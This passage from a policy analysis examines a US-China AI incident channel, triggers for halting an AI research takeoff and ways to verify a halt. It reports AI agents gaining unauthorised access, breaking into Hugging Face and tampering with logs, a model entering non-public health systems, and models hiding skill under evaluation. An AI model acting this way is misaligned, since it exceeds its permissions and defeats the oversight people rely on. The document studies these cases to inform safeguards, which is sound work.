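The 1998 US-China mechanism has been much less effective in practice. When Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea in March 2009, the two governments issued contradictory accounts, and FAS concluded that the mechanism was evidently inadequate. Rush Doshi, writing for Brookings in 2020, judged the US-China arrangements less binding, detailed and effective than the US-Soviet agreement, and noted that they left out China's coast guard and maritime militia. The two countries had rarely used their crisis lines, even in crises such as the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

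This is partly because the two governments want different things. American officials want their crews to be safe in international waters. China wants that too, but it also wants foreign forces out of the waters near its coast, and close encounters help to discourage them. A US admiral quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If so, Beijing gives up something significant by accepting a rule that makes encounters safer, whereas Moscow gave up almost nothing except in places like the Black Sea.

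The arrangement also lacks political weight. The 1972 agreement was between governments, whereas the later texts bind only defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. It froze top-level military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. According to BenarNews' *US, China rebuild military-to-military contacts, as Beijing warns about Taiwan*, two years passed before the governments agreed on contact between their regional commanders. Shugart thinks Chinese officials regard these lines as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, but American officials see them as most useful when relations are at their worst. If A and B disagreed in this way, B might stop answering the line in the week the trigger occurred.

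### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. According to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, which is part of the existing trade consultations. They held a first exchange during trade talks in New York and Washington that September, planned another by the end of November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

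The leaders then met in Washington. On the second day Trump ruled out any move towards guardrails and said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later both governments announced the dialogue and the channel in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

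Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other. The two governments deliberately postponed some of these details. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries meant to take up specifics at the next round (*What the US-China AI dialogue will discuss in November*). On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when that round would be and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry referred the question to another department (Wallstreetcn, *When will the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue take place?*).

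Bessent gave slightly more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the basic operating details were still not public.

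| Question | Naval agreement of 1972 | AI channel, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count? | Collisions, damage and other incidents between the two sides' ships and aircraft | "Serious incidents" involving a country's models, with no public definition |
| Who answers? | Naval attachés, with naval delegations meeting yearly | Not announced |
| How fast? | Three to five days' warning of dangerous activities | Promptly, with no stated deadline |
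| What follows a report? | Private discussion between the navies | Not announced |
| What follows a failure to report? | The other navy raises the matter itself | Not announced |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two had agreed it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions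 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the incident channel. They also don't make clear whether He and Bessent held the separate round of the dialogue due by the end of the month. After Shenzhen, the public record contains a principle about weapons and an intention to have guardrails, but the five questions in the table remain open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

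### What an undefined channel could miss

EconoTimes reports an incident that shows how much depends on the definition. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Washington could reasonably regard this as a matter between a company and Australia, while Beijing could just as reasonably regard it as a model acting outside its developer's intentions, which is the kind of event the channel is for. If the system had been Chinese, and officials in Beijing had found the intrusion before anyone notified them, they might have taken it for an American cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving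 notice and a common understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A takeoff might produce no incident. A's automated researchers could raise the pace of progress tenfold while working exactly as intended. A would then have nothing to report through the channel, as Bessent describes it, even as it moved further ahead of B. A warning system for accidents could reduce the risk that A and B misread each other, but B would learn nothing from it about the development it fears most unless the two states also agreed to report capability milestones.

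Both leaders have endorsed the dialogue, so it starts with more authority than the 1998 maritime agreement had. But the two officials who run it are also the chief trade negotiators, with tariffs, chips and rare earths on the same agenda, so a trade dispute could disrupt it. The trade truce expires in January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, the sort of step that has led Beijing to suspend other contacts. The naval reviews survived the worst years of the Cold War partly because naval officers ran them and kept to naval business. A and B could likewise give the incident line to a technical office that stays open whatever happens to the trade talks.

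### How much the two governments could promise now

Most specialists want the channel but disagree about what to add to it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the California nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war supports their argument, because the American and Soviet navies already had a year and a half of practice when it began.

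Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offer a more detailed plan in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose a standing body that would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and the governments would introduce the structure in phases. The plan would fill most of the gaps in the table.

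Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 maritime agreement as their model, which is an odd choice given its record. They argue that it shows Washington and Beijing can keep talking when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in the dialogue. That is a fair reading of the yearly consultations, but the crisis lines did much worse, and an AI incident line is closer to those. Post-incident review may be the most valuable thing to borrow, and the Soviet agreement is the better model for it because it let an admiral admit a fault in private.

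Chinese commentary has gone further on incident reporting. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. Without reports, it argues, nobody can build the record of cases needed to understand how the risks develop. Beijing has not adopted the proposal, and penalties are easier for a commentator to call for than for a government to accept. Still, the proposal counts against the assumption that only Americans want firm procedures.

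In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for keeping obligations out of the dialogue. They want technical experts to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and failures that damage critical infrastructure. The experts should not negotiate or aim for a treaty, or even for shared norms. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a former US official's hope for modest mutual limits on AI development. They also think an industry analyst's idea of agreed red lines is premature, though red lines might come later, after the two sides have built some trust. They do allow for a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happens, so the September channel fits their plan.

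They cite an earlier failure as a reason for caution. When the two governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. Putting trade negotiators in charge of the new dialogue makes a repeat more likely, unless both governments also send people who know how to test a model.

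Sheehan (2026) takes a similar position, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment). In his view, binding and enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. He argues that each country should make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and that the two should exchange testing methods and warnings where this helps both. Officials would not need to trust each other. They can soon tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which gives each government some basis for predicting what the other will do.

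This is hard to dispute as a description of late 2026. On the day Trump endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he would not allow strong regulation to control or suppress the technology. Shugart adds that negotiating a confidence-building agreement can use up trust, and that China tends to want trust before it will accept verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. A pause with inspectors in data centres would raise that disagreement immediately. A and B could start with an incident line because it needs no inspectors.

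Parallel action is less suited to steps that would greatly reduce a state's lead, though. Suppose the two invented states are both moving at today's pace and A decides to test every new model for an extra week. A's lead of seven months barely changes, so the tests may be worthwhile whatever B does. If A instead stopped for three months, its lead would fall to four months if it stopped alone but stay at seven if B stopped too. A might add the tests purely for its own safety, but it would have a strong reason to make a halt conditional on B also halting. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly exclude that kind of reciprocity from the dialogue, so their approach can lead to better testing but probably not to a joint halt.

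Sheehan accepts that working in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. In a fast takeoff, they would have to negotiate a halt during the crisis, helped only by the contacts and vocabulary the dialogue had produced by then.

Governments that cannot yet promise a pause could still make a conditional commitment to notify each other. They could agree, for example, that "within 24 hours of learning that a model has operated outside its developer's control, a state informs the other through the channel, and the other acknowledges within six hours." States already exchange promises of this kind about missile launches. Reporting would be riskier than it was for the navies, because a report could embarrass a leading company or reveal what its models can do. Breaches would also be harder to detect, since neither state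 would have a direct way of knowing about an incident the other kept quiet. But some incidents will come out anyway, through their victims, company disclosures or the press, and the yearly review could then check whether the government had reported them.

A and B could later add a second clause requiring the same message when AI systems do more than half of the research at any developer. The clause would not oblige anyone to stop the research. B would hear about the acceleration from A's government as well as from its own spies. Officials on both sides could also practise declaring that a trigger had been met before anything important depended on it.

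## Choosing the trigger

If state A only has to tell state B when AI does more than half of the research at one of A's companies, A loses little by counting honestly. If the same count obliges A to stop training, A's officials have a reason to undercount, and B's have a reason to claim that the true figure is higher. Drafters therefore need a trigger that both states can check and neither can easily fake. It also has to come early enough for a halt to be worthwhile.

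### Computing power

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to write down. The developer can work out how many calculations a training run used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Outsiders can make a rough estimate, because the chips come from a handful of suppliers and use a lot of electricity.

Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, that range covers more than eight years of progress. Heim and Koessler, whose work they review, treat a threshold as a first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, and would revise it as often as every couple of months.

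Developers could also exploit the counting rules. Specialists disagree about whether to count only the computing used in the main training run or to include later refinement and running the model. Under the narrower count, A could keep its main run just below the limit and use its remaining chips for refinement.

Timing is a bigger problem. A trigger set at the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would be met on the day the treaty took effect, because existing models already exceed it. A much higher trigger might never be met. Chan and colleagues focus on acceleration from better software alone, running on the same chips, and developers can also keep improving a model long after its main training run. A takeoff could therefore be well advanced before any training run crossed the threshold, though computing power is still a sensible way to decide which developers the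 promise covers.

### Tested capabilities

A capability test looks at what a model can do, whatever went into training it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a follow-up to the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments, uses the word "tripwire" for a capability that should bring costly precautions into force. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, suggests six:

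- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of that kind;
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it achieves;
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software vulnerabilities;
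- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

Karnofsky chose capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, that testers could define precisely, and that would be hard to make safe. Each also had to carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

Only the last tripwire describes a takeoff, since a model could cross any of the others while research continued at its usual pace. Karnofsky counts it as crossed if AI can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or if AI progress becomes dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. The first condition may be met too late for A and B, because a halt on new training would leave A's automated researchers working.

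Karnofsky's main proposal for testing is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, testers might see whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as hard as making such a weapon. For AI research, they might give the model months of the real work that a company's research staff do. If a model does well, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the capability, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

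Easier tests are useful mainly when a model fails them. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. As models improve, a trigger that relies on easy tests will therefore produce more false alarms.

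Testers are also running out of hard tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in one research benchmark in 2024 and had exhausted the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of its tests. Once models reach the top of the scale, the panel can no longer tell a model that has barely crossed the threshold from one far beyond it.

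Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that standard alignment evaluations failed to tell ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. Those evaluations tested motives, but a model that behaves differently under observation could also hide its skill. Its developer could hide that skill too, by training the model to do badly on the listed tasks or by submitting a weaker version. A and B could make this harder by letting the panel keep its tasks secret and choose which internal model to examine.

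### The share of research that AI does

The most direct approach is to measure the automation itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Companies hold most of the data, but governments could collect the sensitive parts confidentially, and outsiders could estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources. The paper recommends reading several metrics together rather than relying on any single one. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

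Anthropic already publishes a figure that could serve as a trigger, the share of its research work that AI "led". It rates research tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It reported that AI led 26% of the work in August 2026, and that share had risen by about five percentage points a month since March. At that rate it would pass half around January 2027, so if states adopted "more than half" as their trigger today, the trigger might be met before they had any inspectors in place.

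A company that wanted to stay below half could break its projects into small tasks and have an employee direct each one, so that the same work would count as AI "collaborating", one level down. Cruder measures have already lost most of their value. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. Neither figure is a good measure of how fast the research is going. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. Anthropic used one to support its assessment of the risks from automated research, but METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results were of little use in judging the overall risk.

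Companies also choose what to publish and when. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a value at which any of these metrics would lead to limits.

Their alternative is to test whether people still understand the research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, that work stops until they can, and repeated failures suspend the team's right to release anything. Pistillo and colleagues would instead plant flaws in the work of AI agents and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues would also time how long people take to deal with an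 alert. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and reviewers continued to handle about 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear, so a growing queue could serve as an alarm for governments.

These tests are harder to pass by relabelling work, and they might give an earlier warning, because people can lose track of research well before AI leads half of it. But they measure control, and B worries mainly about speed, because a takeoff could put A permanently ahead even if the company kept excellent oversight of it.

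### The pace of progress

Karnofsky's other definition of the research tripwire, a dramatic acceleration by any mechanism, would address B's worry directly, but the two states would also have to agree that an acceleration had happened. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capabilities that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, shows that the size of an acceleration can depend heavily on when the analyst assumes it began. Anthropic had fitted trends to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the same data, growth became 1.86 times as fast if the faster trend begins with the model Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins with the next version, Opus 4.6. If A and B had agreed to halt when the pace doubled, A could cite the first figure to justify further training while B cited the second to demand a halt.

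Drafters can prevent that argument by fixing the index, formula and comparison period in the treaty, but they cannot remove the delay, because analysts need time to tell a new trend from one unusually good model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, using data that extend to November 2025, nineteen months later. The finding can also depend on who does the analysis. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's benchmarking showed a new, faster trend in 2026, while Epoch AI's independent work showed no recent speed-up as of August.

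Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule that avoids the question of speed. Each time a company finished training a new frontier model, it would wait 60 to 90 days before using that model for AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. The trigger is simple, although a developer could try to present a new model as an update to an old one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied the rule to a published model of takeoff and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers kept using the previous model during the wait. Such a rule could slow the approach to a takeoff, but A and B would still need a signal for the halt.

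### Serious incidents

An accident can persuade leaders who have ignored benchmark results. In July 2026, OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If a treaty had named "an AI system attacking a third party outside its developer's control" as its trigger, that condition would have been met that month.

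Somebody has to report the event, though. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, would require developers to report critical incidents to the government within 72 hours. Until laws like this are in force, A's own government might not know that the trigger had occurred, in which case it could not use the alert channel to inform B's government.

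The severity threshold is also hard to set. Apollo Research distinguishes three levels: minor deviations, "bounded" loss of control, which can do great damage but which people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control. Pistillo and colleagues identify a series of bounded incidents in 2026, involving all the leading AI companies. A trigger at the bounded level would therefore have stopped training repeatedly, while one at the strict level might come too late for people to contain the system. State A could also conceal an incident, and state B could exaggerate one or even provoke it by breaking into A's systems. Finally, a well-run takeoff might involve no accident at all, so a trigger based on incidents could miss it. An incident is therefore a better reason to call an immediate review than to begin a halt of several months.

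### A panel's judgement

A panel of experts, as in MacAskill's plan for a one-month convention, could weigh all this evidence and recognise a takeoff that looked different from what the drafters expected. Many researchers doubt that any fixed line could do this. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split over regulatory red lines. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people fear (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues).

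Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency. A panel would need it, because it can judge only what it is allowed to see. Even in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, a planned check on how much computing power the company gave to safety work was dropped midway, Pistillo and colleagues report.

The choice of members could also decide the result. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, so A could nominate sceptics and B people who expected a takeoff. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could bridge such disagreements, but under its own scheme for the United States, the government would only consider a response when a threshold was crossed. If A and B were obliged only to consider a halt, they would have to negotiate one during the crisis.

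### Triggering too early and too late

Every trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm stops useful research in both states, gives countries outside the agreement time to catch up, and makes leaders less likely to act on the next alarm. A missed takeoff lets state A get far ahead while state B believes nothing has happened.

Suppose the panel reviews one test every month for 24 months, and the test has a 2% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of getting through all 24 reviews without a false alarm is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, which leaves a 38% chance of at least one. If the panel requires two independent tests to agree, the monthly chance of a false alarm falls to 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, and the two-year chance falls to about 1%.

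Requiring both tests to be met makes a real takeoff easier to miss. If each test detects 80% of real takeoffs, and their misses are independent, both detect the same one only 64% of the time. Other rules balance missed takeoffs against false alarms differently.

| Rule for declaring the trigger | At least one false alarm in 24 months | Real takeoff caught at the first review |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 38% | 80% |
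| Both of two tests | 1% | 64% |
| Either of two tests | 62% | 96% |
| At least two of three tests | 3% | 90% |

At ten times today's pace, each month of delay adds nine months to A's lead. The rule that requires both tests misses 36% of takeoffs at the first review, and those misses alone add an average of about three months to B's lag. The two-out-of-three rule adds about one month.

Leaders would also have more reason to believe an alarm under the two-out-of-three rule than one from a single test. Assume that a takeoff has a 2% chance of beginning in any month. In 1,000 months, there would be 20 takeoffs, and a single test would catch 16. It would also give about 20 false alarms in the other 980 months, so fewer than half of its alarms would be right, compared with about 94% under the two-out-of-three rule. A president deciding whether to stop the country's leading AI companies would have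 good reason to ignore the single test.

All this depends on the tests being independent. If all three relied on figures from A's companies, one false report could defeat them together. A model that hid its abilities could also fail every capability test at once. If the tests always erred together, the panel would be back to 38% and 80%. A and B would do better to combine different kinds of evidence: a secret research test, the companies' records of who leads the work, and planted flaws to check whether people are still in control. The error rates here are invented, and nobody can measure a detection rate for takeoffs before one has happened. But the panel could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the tests for several months before the promise took effect.

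### Lessons from oil and pandemics

In November 1974, a year after Arab oil producers cut supplies, a group of industrial countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which set rules for sharing oil through the new International Energy Agency. If the group lost, or could reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption, every member had to cut consumption by 7% and share the remaining oil under a set formula. If the loss reached 12%, the required cut rose to 10%. Members also had to hold emergency stocks, at first enough to replace 60 days of net imports and later 90.

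From 1974 to the large stock release of March 2026, the members never activated the group-wide 7% trigger. The Iranian revolution of 1979 cut oil supply by less than 7%, yet prices more than doubled as buyers rushed to build up reserves. The drafters had based the trigger on lost supply, but much of the damage came from higher prices. Governments settled instead for voluntarily cutting demand by about 5%, with mixed results.

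In 1984 they added a more flexible procedure that let them release stocks together without waiting for a 7% loss. The governments have since decided jointly to release stocks during the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Libyan civil war in 2011, and twice after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2026, when the war with Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most in the agency's history.

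The stocks proved more useful than the trigger because governments could release them quickly whatever the cause of the shortage. This is encouraging for advance preparation in general, but less so for a plan that leaves A free to decide when to halt. Releasing oil helps lower the price a country itself pays, whereas A would give up the chance to extend its lead if it halted.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds left almost nothing to discretion. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of them to investors, who earned high interest. If an outbreak met set conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries instead of being repaid. A coronavirus outbreak had to have lasted at least twelve weeks and caused at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases in the eligible countries had to be growing.

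The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. An outside modelling firm did not confirm until April that the outbreak had met the conditions of the World Bank's pandemic bonds, and the Bank then allocated about $196 million to 64 countries. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died across the border.

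The bonds' conditions were strict partly because investors would lose money in a false alarm and wanted terms they could price. A would be in a similar position when negotiating with B. Because it would have the most to lose from an early halt, it would ask for more tests, higher thresholds and longer confirmation periods, each of which would sound prudent. If A were progressing at ten times today's pace, a twelve-week waiting period would add about 25 months to its lead. The bonds did eventually pay, and no government could block the payment once the figures were in, but nobody could waive a badly chosen condition while there was still time to contain the outbreak.

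### Who declares the trigger

If either state could declare the trigger alone, B could stop A's training whenever A was about to finish an important model. If both had to agree, A could prevent any halt by denying that a takeoff had begun. This resembles the choice between "either" and "both" in the table, except that a state can choose its answer to suit its interests. Majority voting can't settle a disagreement between two states, and in a larger agreement the votes would probably follow alliances.

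The oil agreement has a better default, because one reluctant member cannot block the emergency measures by withholding its consent. The agency's permanent staff make the initial finding. A committee of members meets within 48 hours to check the data and has another 48 hours to report. The governing board must then meet within 48 hours, and the measures go ahead unless it decides otherwise by a special majority within a final 48 hours.

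The timetable would be too slow for AI. The four steps could take eight days, and members then have 15 more to carry out the measures. If A were moving at ten times today's pace, its seven-month lead would nearly double in those 23 days.

A and B could keep the default and shorten the process. They might appoint a panel of five, with two members from each state and a chair from a third country whom both accept. All five would serve fixed terms so that neither government could replace them in a crisis. If two of the three tests came back positive, the halt would begin automatically, and the panel would have seven days to examine the evidence. Cancelling the halt would take four votes, so A would need to persuade at least one of B's members. If the panel deadlocked, the halt would stay in place.

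Two further rules would limit abuse. If a state refused the panel access to a scheduled test, the panel would count that test as positive, so A could not avoid a halt by hiding the data. B could demand an extra review after a serious incident, but its demand alone would not stop anyone's training.

A short first stage also makes false alarms easier to accept. If the panel cancels a mistaken halt after a week, A and B each lose a week of research, and A keeps its seven-month lead as long as both stopped. The drafters could therefore choose more sensitive tests than they would if every alarm immediately triggered a six-month halt.

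## Putting verification in place before it is needed

From the first day of a halt, each government needs to be able to see whether the other has stopped. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that when an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if AI's risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might keep going.

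### What the two states would have to check

To confirm a halt, A and B would each have to know how many advanced AI chips the other has, which data centres hold them, what the chips are computing, and what the other's researchers and their AI systems are working on. Even perfect logs from every listed data centre would be weak evidence of a halt if a tenth of the chips were somewhere else.

It is especially hard to tell from outside what the chips are computing, because the same hardware can train a model or run one (inference). During a halt, A would want its hospitals, banks and software companies to keep using AI, so its data centres would stay busy. B's inspectors would have to distinguish this ordinary use from the training of a new model.

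Some specialists would start with a narrower check, that the chips run only permitted models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in this approach but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. Checking training is harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

The narrower check would also fail to detect A's automated researchers, because their work is itself inference. To halt research, B also needs to know who is using the models and for what.

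### What each method can show

Satellites can find construction sites, power lines and cooling equipment without the other side's permission, and thermal images give a rough idea of how heavily a site is being used. But a data centre serving customers at full power looks much like one training a model at full power. A spy may find out which one it is doing, although a government often can't share the spy's evidence with anyone else, including a panel that has to confirm a breach.

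Chip records can point to computing power that satellites miss, since only a few companies make advanced AI chips. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja suggest requiring the leading producers to hand over production and sales records and comparing the totals with the chips at declared sites. Those records would have a large gap from the start. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers.

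Chips could also be used to help verify their own location. A chip would exchange signals with several servers, and the delays would show roughly where it was. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret identifying key and use it to fake the location.

Inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately with current technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, because the existing fences and cameras are probably good enough if both sides can watch them. The paper draws on the rules of START, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under an earlier treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk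 from 1988, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah.

Counting chips does not reveal how they are being used. MIRI suggests requiring data centres to log their work, rerunning a fraction of it on hardware both sides trust, and checking power use and network traffic for telltale patterns. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so limiting those connections would also help. A determined cheat could still defeat the indirect methods, particularly as developers get better at spreading one training run across many sites.

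Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese auditors would work on site at the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. The companies already keep most of this material, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Auditors could have AI agents search the records, question staff, and examine the jobs that use the most computing power. This is the most direct check on research, because auditors could see how long AI agents worked without supervision and how much computing power the agents received.

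In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) rely more on accounting. Each company would log all its computing, and auditors would separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. In their example, a slowdown cuts that research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They concede that the basic version could not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

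Devices near the chips could replace some of this access. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on the network cables help record what a data centre does. The owner keeps the full record and gives the other state a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. The other state then picks records at random. The owner enters them into a secure facility, which repeats the computation to check them and releases only an answer in an agreed format.

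Random checks can be powerful if the records are complete. Suppose 1% of A's logged jobs are forbidden training and B checks 300 jobs at random. The chance that all 300 are permitted is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so B catches A about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% of the jobs are forbidden, B catches A about 26% of the time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sensibly requires that inspectors be very likely to catch any cheating large enough to matter.

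These devices are still at the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a system that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds a few dozen chips, whereas the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

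Employees could reveal a secret project that monitoring equipment fails to detect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists legal protection for whistleblowers, along with audits, software and hardware, as a way to check developers. This protection would help less if the government itself had ordered the project.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | State in late 2026 |
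|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Large sites, construction, power use | What the chips are computing | In use |
| Chip records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips | Producers hold records, but no shared register exists |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips at a site, removals, tampering | Unlisted sites and most details of the computing | Technology ready, access not agreed |
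| Auditors inside companies | Research activity and computing budgets | Projects elsewhere, forged records | Technology ready, untried between rival states |
| Network taps and repeated computation | Whether sampled work matches the owner's records | Work that bypasses the taps | Small pilots |
| Tamper-proof chips | Location and use | Attacks by a capable state | Research |

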